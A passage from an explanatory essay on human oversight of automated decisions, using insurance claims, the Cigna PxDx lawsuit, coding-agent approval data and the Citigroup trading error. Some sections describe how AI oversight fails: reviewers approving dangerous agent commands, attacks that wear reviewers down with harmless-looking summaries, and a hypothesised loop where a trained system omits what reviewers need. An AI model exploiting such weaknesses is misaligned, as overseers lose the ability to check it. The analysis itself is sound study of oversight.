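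The AI also made experts more accurate on average. Experts working alone were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. Hurried experts with the AI were therefore more accurate on average than unhurried experts without it, so relying on it a little more may have been sensible when they had ten seconds. The results were less favourable at the 25 per cent threshold, where experts followed the AI to the wrong side 38 times and to the right side 29 times.

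Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found a larger effect in an experiment with laypeople, who chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise it recommended either a wrong medicine or a less effective one that earned half marks. Some people saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it. People under time pressure had a 60-second timer for each puzzle. They could take longer, but the timer turned red.

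In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without timers. The table gives the averages, with those for people without timers first.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| AI's answer shown with the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

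Among people who saw the AI's answer with the puzzle, the timers reduced the share of AI errors they caught from 59 per cent to 41. Their accuracy score fell by only 0.03, because the AI was right more often than not. But the AI alone would have scored 0.70, so the timers cut what people added to it from 0.07 to 0.04. A manager who tracked only speed and accuracy would probably still consider the timers a success.

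An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, did not find a clear effect. The researchers switched the timers on and off every five minutes, and the share of poor advice that people followed rose only from 51 to 56 per cent with the timers on, which could be chance. People who had worked with the timers tended to keep up the pace after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If claims handlers do the same, a team that learns to skim during a busy month may continue after the workload falls.

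Reviewers also face pressure from the consequences of being wrong. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task at which people do little better than chance. Participants gave an initial answer, saw advice from an AI that was wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. For a third of the reviews, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For another third, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. For the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

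The time limit slightly lowered accuracy. Participants took about 30 seconds per review without it, so it should hardly have mattered, but they rushed and finished in 20. One admitted simply going with the AI's decision in the timed cases. When participants risked losing money, they spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. An employer who penalises mistakes to make up for a heavy caseload may therefore get slower reviewers who are no more accurate, at least when a closer look at the evidence reveals little.

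More time does not help everyone equally. In Zhi, Kumar and Lee's *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's offer to settle a dispute over polluted water. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of their time, and some not at all. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents.

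People given 10 minutes to write an essay scored between 3.5 and 3.8 points if they had the chatbot from the start, 2.8 if they didn't have it, and 1.9 if they got it late. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own scored 5.8, while those who began with the chatbot scored 4.5 to 4.7. The individual gaps in the 30-minute groups could be chance, but overall, the effect of chatbot access clearly depended on the time allowed. The extra 20 minutes added three or four points for people who began on their own and only about one for those who began with the chatbot. Writing an essay is not the same as checking a recommendation, but the result suggests that giving a reviewer more time may help less if she reads the AI's answer first.

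The experiments conflict on whether hurried people follow AI more. Swaroop and colleagues also describe research by Cao and colleagues in which people with less time to reconsider their own answers usually relied on the AI less. Perhaps hurried people keep the first answer they have, whether it is an AI answer shown with the case or one they gave before seeing the AI's. The hotel experiment fits this explanation less well because some participants gave in to the AI after answering for themselves, though they had little reason to trust their own guesses.

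The samples also limit the conclusions. Only the pathology experts did a task from their own profession, and Rosbach and colleagues recruited all 28 through an existing professional network. The other participants came from an online platform, and Swaroop and colleagues divided their 316 participants among eight groups. No participant faced a backlog that carried over to the next day. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown.

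### How workload creates the pressure

An organisation that has never set a time limit for reviews still sets one in effect when it decides how many people will review how many cases:

time per case = reviewers × working seconds per reviewer ÷ cases

Suppose an insurer has 20 reviewers, each with six productive hours a day. If its software produces 7,200 recommendations a day, the reviewers have one minute for each. If a file takes six minutes to read, they can read only 1,200 a day, and the insurer would need 120 reviewers to read all 7,200.

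The insurer could have the team read 1,200 files properly and let the other 6,000 through unread. Suppose 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong and a careful reader catches 60 per cent of the errors she sees. If the insurer picks the 1,200 files at random, they will contain about 60 of the day's 360 errors, and the reviewers will catch about 36. The process as a whole would then catch only 10 per cent of the errors, even though each reviewer catches 60 per cent of those in the files she reads.

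Alternatively, the team could spend a minute on every file. This would catch more errors if a one-minute skim finds more than 10 per cent of them. Hurried reviewers may also reject more correct recommendations, which would affect the break-even calculation in the previous section. Skimming is therefore not always the worse use of limited time, but an insurer that skims should not tell a customer or a regulator that its staff read every file.

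AI can quickly make this problem worse, because software can double its output overnight, much faster than an insurer can double its trained staff. People who approve an AI agent's requests to act face the same problem.

### Why delays make reviewers hurry

A team with just enough capacity on paper will still fall behind, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. The simplest standard model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in order. Cases arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer is busy for a fraction u of her time, the average wait before she starts on a case is

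wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × average review time

At 80 per cent, u ÷ (1 − u) is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, so a case waits four review times on average. At 95 per cent, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, so the average wait is 19 review times.

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait, in review times | Average wait if a review takes six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 54 minutes |
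| 95% | 19 | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 9 hours 54 minutes |

Waits grow sharply as a reviewer gets busier because she can clear a backlog only in the time left over from new cases. If new cases take up 80 per cent of her time, she has 12 spare minutes in an average hour, but at 95 per cent she has only three. The backlog from a bad morning then takes four times as long to clear, and another may start before she has finished. She also can't save idle minutes from quiet periods to use later.

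She can, however, shorten her reviews. Suppose she is busy 95 per cent of the time and cuts each review from six minutes to five. She is now busy 79 per cent of the time, and the average wait falls from 114 minutes to 19. Her manager will see the shorter queue the same day, but any errors she misses may not be discovered until a customer complains weeks later, if at all. Reviewers can therefore gradually start skimming even if they are conscientious and nobody tells them to hurry.

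Real teams differ from this model. Twenty reviewers who share one queue have shorter waits than one reviewer who is equally busy, but their waits also rise steeply near full capacity. If files arrive faster than the team can read them, the queue grows without limit. The insurer with 7,200 recommendations a day and time to read 1,200 would add 6,000 files to its backlog daily. Whatever its manual requires, its reviewers will have to skim, let files through unread or keep customers waiting indefinitely.

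### Cigna and PxDx

The American health insurer Cigna is defending a lawsuit over reviews that allegedly took almost no time. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. It drew on internal documents and accounts from former executives. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said.

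Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checks whether a treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. News reports and court documents describe it as an algorithm. It may be much simpler than the AI systems in the experiments, but it raises the same question about the person who signs off on its output. ProPublica reported that the doctors refused 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* also gives these figures. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), ProPublica also reported that one doctor refused as many as 60,000 claims in a month.

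If the figures are right, the doctors spent a total of 100 hours on the 300,000 refusals, an average of 1.2 seconds each. At six minutes per file, they would have needed 30,000 hours. But if a doctor approved a large batch of refusals with one click, she may not have looked at any of the claims in it. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients who sued Cigna allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

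The patients filed their lawsuit in federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna called it "baseless" in a statement carried by InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. The company said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, the claims in the complaint had not, and one of the original plaintiffs was not a Cigna customer. It also said PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment. This answers the charge that PxDx keeps patients from being treated, but a patient may still have to pay the bill if the insurer refuses the claim.

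On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed some of the plaintiffs to continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in the interests of members of the health plans it administers and had broken California's unfair competition law.

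The plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors used the algorithm. According to Courthouse News, Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for wrongful denial of benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the benefits, but he let them amend their complaint. He also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs on the ground that PxDx had not handled their cases. Cigna supported this with an affidavit from one of its doctors, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients can't easily dispute such evidence,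 because a refusal letter need not mention the software and the insurer holds the records.

The ruling did not establish that the doctors left the files unread. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a plausible legal claim. Drozd interpreted the wording of the plans, but he made no finding about the 1.2 seconds, the 300,000 refusals or whether any refusal was medically wrong, and he set no minimum time for a review. In its May 2025 answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied every allegation it did not expressly admit, and denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken the federal law on employee benefit plans.

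By August 2026, the two sides had exchanged most of their documents, including nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna, and questioned several witnesses. They were coordinating this work with a Connecticut class action that also concerns PxDx. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), dated 24 August, they asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to argue that the case should go ahead as a class action. Under their proposal, written arguments on that question would continue until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027, so a verdict on how the doctors worked is probably at least a year away.

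### When is a short review enough?

Some cases are simple. A reviewer doesn't need six minutes to see that a customer has submitted the same claim twice, or that a policy ended before the damage occurred. If most of the 7,200 recommendations are like this, an average of 60 seconds each may leave plenty of time for the hard ones.

Swaroop and colleagues found some support for this in an exploratory analysis of people who solved puzzles with timers. Participants sometimes saw the AI's answer with the puzzle and sometimes only after giving their own. On easy puzzles, those most inclined to follow bad advice were about as accurate either way, but faster when they saw the AI's answer immediately. On hard puzzles, answering first slowed them down but raised their accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent. The analysis covers only part of one group, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

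The researchers wrote the puzzles, so they knew which were easy, and they made the easy and hard ones look alike. An insurer has to work out which claims are easy. A burst pipe and a slow leak may both reach the handler as water damage in a kitchen, with the same policy exclusion on the screen. Letting the software decide which claims need only a quick look has the same weakness as a confidence threshold, because a misread photograph can make a difficult claim look simple.

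The insurer could test whether its short reviews are good enough by having experienced reviewers redo a random sample of them, with the full file, enough time and no sight of the original decision. Redoing 300 files at six minutes each would take 30 hours. If the reviewers found no wrong decisions, the insurer could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 1 per cent, assuming the second decisions were reliable. Whether that is good enough depends on the number of cases and the harm from each error, since 1 per cent of 300,000 refusals would be 3,000 people.

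A low error rate would still not show that the short review contributed anything, because the software might have been right without it. To test the review, the insurer could plant known errors among the supposedly simple cases and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch almost none, the low error rate is due to the software. The insurer might then have grounds to automate these decisions openly, if the law and its contracts allow it, but it could not fairly present the reviewer's click as a safeguard.

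Review times can provide further evidence. If reviewers spend a few seconds on most files and ten minutes on others, they may be picking out the cases that need attention, and the insurer can check whether the longer reviews went to the harder cases. If they spend about the same few seconds on every file, including those that experienced reviewers later find difficult, they probably aren't distinguishing easy cases from hard ones.

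## What can people still control when the system acts by itself?

Software can now process a claim from the first form to the final payment without a human handler. A person can still control the software by approving each action before it takes effect, by watching it and stepping in, or by reviewing its decisions afterwards.

| Position | What the person does at the insurer | What the control depends on |
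|---|---|---|
| Approving | Confirms each payment or refusal before the software issues it | Time and attention for every request, and enough information to see what it will do |
| Watching | Follows the decisions as the software makes them and can halt it | A visible sign of trouble, the authority to act on it and a stop mechanism that works quickly |
| Reviewing afterwards | Rechecks finished decisions | Complete records, a good choice of cases to check and harm that somebody can still undo |

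A person who must approve each decision can prevent a wrongful refusal, while a person who monitors the system can only limit how many are issued. Reviewing decisions afterwards works if the harm can be reversed. An insurer that wrongly refuses a householder's claim can pay it later with interest, but a driver who challenges an automated deactivation by a company such as Uber has already lost the work.

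People tend to move from approving a system's actions to watching it work as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An AI agent is a system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work compared with 5 per cent for new users.

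Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still actively monitor the agent. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't prove that someone caught a mistake. In 17 per cent of cases, people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Approval fatigue

People who see the same kind of request dozens of times a day tend to stop reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The person who approves an agent's requests usually has her own work to finish, and the agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than she can read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automation weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals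 as evidence of success when they train the next system, which may then produce plans that are easy to approve but leave out what the reviewer needed to know.

The position paper draws on other people's research, and its training loop is a hypothesis. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) now provides direct evidence on approvals, reporting that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if only 1 per cent were dangerous. The same users also reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, so they don't simply agree to everything. They may look harder at plans because plans come up less often and contain more to disagree with.

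Anthropic also ran an experiment with planted errors. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request on the screen. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

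The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, because nothing they cared about could break. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. And Anthropic was testing its own product, an automated check that replaces most of these approvals. But the catch rate is so low that real users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

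Adding agents multiplies the requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents outpace the people checking them "oversight saturation" and warns that it can happen long before any failure reveals it. An attacker could also exploit this saturation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

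A system that asks for approval only once, when the work is finished, makes fewer requests, but each one is harder to judge. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked only whether the result seemed to work. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

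The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

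In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required check, but often it could not have revealed the defect. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but failed to recognise it. An employer who counts clicks, tests or questions as proof of oversight would therefore give credit for many checks that could not have revealed a defect.

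Defects that caused a visible failure were easier to notice, and they may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may not be reliable. The silent defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent.

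### How much happens before a system stops?

A person who watches a system needs to be able to stop it, and stopping takes time. The number of decisions that the system makes in the meantime is

decisions before the halt = decision rate × (time to notice + time to agree + time to stop)

Suppose the insurer's software makes 20 decisions a minute and starts refusing valid claims because of a faulty update. An analyst notices the rise in refusals after 30 minutes, she and her manager take another 15 to agree on a halt, and an engineer needs 5 to carry it out. In those 50 minutes, the software has made 1,000 decisions. Not all of them will be wrong, so somebody has to review them to find the ones that are.

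| Change | Decisions before the halt |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 |
| Stop instantly instead of in 5 minutes | 900 |
| Notice after 15 minutes instead of 30 | 700 |
| Halt first and discuss it afterwards | 700 |
| Run at 10 decisions a minute instead of 20 | 500 |

A better stop button helps least here because stopping was already the quickest step. A fault that produces plausible decisions would probably take more than half an hour to notice. If the insurer learns of it from complaints that arrive after ten eight-hour working days, the software will have made 96,000 decisions before anyone discusses stopping it.

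An organisation can measure each of these times and set a target for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to deployment. The company's research infrastructure has a central stop system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, which halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI also designed the models' output to stop if the stop system itself goes down.

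The 35 seconds cover only the time to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If staff used the full hour, a system taking 20 actions a minute would take 1,200 actions before they began to stop it, and about 12 more in the 35 seconds.

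OpenAI's rule for serious alerts is useful because it settles in advance what happens when people can't agree. Many organisations do the reverse and keep a system running until someone proves it is faulty. Pausing has drawbacks too, since a false alarm at the insurer would delay valid claims.

A limit built into the software can contain the damage from an unnoticed fault. The insurer could let the software issue at most 200 refusals before a handler checks a sample and releases the next batch. A faulty update could then cause no more than 200 wrongful refusals before someone checked, however long that took. The check would reveal the fault only if the sample were large enough and the handler careful enough.

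### The Citigroup trading error

Events one morning at Citigroup's London-based trading subsidiary tested all of these controls. The software was conventional automation, not AI. It applied fixed limits and split large orders into smaller ones. The case is still useful because two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), documented almost minute by minute what the controls did.

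According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell shares worth $58 million on 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for the dollar value. This created orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total. The trader checked the size in a single field on the screen. Because a data feed was down, the software had multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected that number and carried on.

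At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, and a trader could override only the soft ones. One soft block concerned the total value of the basket, but because the data feed was down, it showed only that the software could not find the value. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. A second box then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

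| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders cancelled them | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | $163 billion |
| They sold on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Citigroup had no hard limit on the whole basket in London. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident. A hard limit based on each stock's usual trading volume would also have cancelled every order, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that took a different route to the market. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its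 price moved too far. Citigroup had loosened that control's threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

The people responsible for monitoring did not stop the trade either. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to a desk that usually dealt with outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds and did not escalate them. As prices fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. A second team's monitoring system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

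The trader noticed the problem on a separate system that measured the desk's risk. At 09:07 it showed a large and growing bet against European shares, but the trader expected the opposite. The trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, after several attempts. Noticing the problem had taken about ten minutes, and finding the error and stopping the trade took another three and a half. Sales averaged about $100 million a minute, and would have been much faster if the software had not been set to spread the orders over the rest of the day.

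Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. Within two weeks the bank had added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5 per cent.

The automatic limits did far more than the people that morning, but their effectiveness depended on how well people had set them. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In June of that year, the firm's internal auditors tested 19 controls in the part of the business that later made the error. They judged four to be badly designed but all 19 to be operating effectively. A soft block that appears on the screen and records the trader's response may pass a test of whether it operates, even if nobody reads it.

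### Does automation erode the skill to take over?

The trader at least knew what the position should have looked like. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation tends to take this kind of knowledge away. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary of her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose skill and awareness of what is going on. Automation takes over the routine work that used to give operators practice and leaves them with the rare cases it can't handle, which need more skill.

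This argument assumes that people need skill in a task to catch a system's errors, and that they lose that skill when the system does the task for them. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support to the first assumption. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference, so practice at supervising agents may not replace practice at programming.

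Recent research on colonoscopy tested whether doctors lose skill after AI is introduced. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

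If AI caused the decline, roughly six in every hundred patients examined without it left with an adenoma that their doctor would previously have found. But the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, especially as they were still performing colonoscopies. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight a growth, a habit that might fade faster than a lost skill would return. This was the only study in which the review found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

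AI might also help people acquire skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI detection later scored better on colonoscopy quality measures than doctors who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could explain the result. It does not contradict the Polish finding, because trainees may learn from seeing what they missed, while experienced doctors may look less carefully when they have AI help.

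Bainbridge's argument is therefore plausible for clinicians but far from proven. An organisation that plans for staff to take over when the system fails should not assume that they still can. The insurer could test this by giving its handlers some complete files without a recommendation and comparing their decisions with those they made before it introduced the software.

### When review adds only delay

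If a reviewer catches almost nothing, her approval slows decisions without making them safer. Anthropic used this argument when it made automated checking the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 per cent. The human testers caught only six that the check would have allowed. Requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 per cent, and made every safe command wait for a click.

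These figures seem to support removing the approvals, but the comparison leaves out safe commands, so it can't show how often the automated check or the testers would have blocked something harmless. It also compares the check with people clicking through requests, not with a rested expert who has time to investigate. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but points out that the check still misses 11 per cent of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison would rather run agents without access to the data and tools that could cause harm.

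The case for full automation is strongest when the organisation has tested the software with and without a human reviewer on its own cases, including unusual ones, and found that the reviewer adds nothing. Full automation also needs hard limits on what the software can do, and monitoring that can trigger a halt before too many decisions go out. Irreversible actions need more caution, but they may be uncommon. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions its models took for business customers and developers appeared irreversible. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

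People affected by the decisions also need someone who can hear an appeal and change the result. That person must know how to decide a case without the software, so the organisation has to keep some staff practised at this even if it no longer needs them for routine work.

The insurer can justify paying small claims automatically more easily than refusing them automatically. It bears the cost of mistaken payments itself, and limits on each payment and on the daily total cap its losses, whereas the householder bears the cost of a wrongful refusal.

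## Who answers for a decision made by several people and systems?

The claims handler who approves a refusal is the last of several people who shaped it. Suppose the householder's pipe did burst overnight, and an investigator later traces how the insurer came to refuse her claim.

| Who | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | The model often mistakes old rust for a slow leak | The model, or how prominently the manual warns about rust |
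| Insurer's data team | The software never receives plumbers' reports, because they come in too many formats | Which documents the software receives |
| Analyst | A lower threshold for recommending refusal saves money | The threshold |
| Claims handler | The recommendation and a short summary | This one decision |
| Claims committee | The software was right in 95 per cent of test cases | Whether to use the software, and for which claims |
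| Executive | Each handler has 120 files a day | The number of handlers |

Nobody in the chain chose to refuse a valid claim. The plumber had reported that the pipe had burst, but the insurer's data team left out plumbers' reports, which seemed harmless because the team hadn't heard about the rust problem. The vendor didn't know that the insurer had left them out. The committee accepted an error rate of 5 per cent because it expected the handlers to catch the errors, while the handlers assumed that the committee would approve only reliable software.

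The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Like Bovens, Thompson preferred to judge each person by her own contribution, and he also asked whether she had acted knowingly and freely. An official who acted in ignorance may still be at fault for failing to find out.

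By this test, the handler has a fair excuse for not knowing about the rust. The vendor has a weaker one, since it knew about the fault and could have warned the insurer more clearly. The executive may never have heard of this claim, but she knew how little time each handler had. Their shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100 per cent, so finding the vendor at fault doesn't make the executive any less responsible.

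### Does a second checker help?

If one reviewer misses too many errors, an organisation may add another. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested this with 144 students in a simple flight simulator. Forty-eight flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to events, such as a gauge entering the red zone. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

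Two-person crews did no better than individuals. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people each missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and their misses were unrelated, they would both miss the same event only about 0.6 times in six.

Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could check the aid. But they missed just as many unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference.

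The co-pilots in this experiment had to divide their attention between checking and a sheet of multiplication problems, and only the pilots could press the buttons. Each person may also have left the watching to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989), people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The simulator result is therefore good evidence against seating a second person in front of the same screen, but weaker evidence against a separate second check.

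Newer work suggests that discussion can also increase reliance on AI. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang and colleagues compared how individuals and groups used an AI model to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the model more than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong.

A second check adds the most protection if the reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the same case. If each misses a share m of the wrong outputs, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

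share both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Suppose each reviewer misses 40 per cent, and the software makes 50 wrong recommendations.

| Correlation between their misses | Share both miss | Wrong recommendations left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 8 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 14 |
| 1 (they miss the same cases) | 40% | 20 |

With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first would have missed. The correlation can be negative if the reviewers have different strengths, such as when one knows plumbing and the other knows policy wording. Together they might then miss fewer than 16 per cent.

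Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same cases, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the wrong recommendations are obvious and each reviewer misses 10 per cent of them, while the other half are subtle and each misses 70 per cent. Each reviewer then misses 40 per cent overall. But they both miss the same 1 per cent of the obvious errors and 49 per cent of the subtle ones, or 25 per cent overall. An organisation that expects them to miss only 16 per cent together (40 per cent of 40 per cent) will let through over 50 per cent more errors than it planned for.

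The insurer must also decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 2 per cent of the correct ones. Suppose a second reviewer is just as accurate and fully independent of the first.

| Rule | Wrong recommendations that get through | Correct recommendations rejected | Total errors |
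|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Two reviewers, and either can reject | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Two reviewers, and both must reject | 32 | Fewer than 1 | 32 |

If either reviewer can reject a recommendation, adding the second reviewer increases the total number of errors, even in the ideal case where the two err independently. If both must reject it, the total falls but more wrong recommendations get through. When the software recommends refusing claims, this means the insurer turns down more valid claims. Letting either reviewer reject prevents 12 more wrongful refusals than a single reviewer, but adds about 19 wrongful payments. That is a good trade if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment. It also takes up to twice as many staff hours.

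### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting supporters in the ground. Three weeks earlier, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group had decided, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police, that Maccabi's supporters should not attend.

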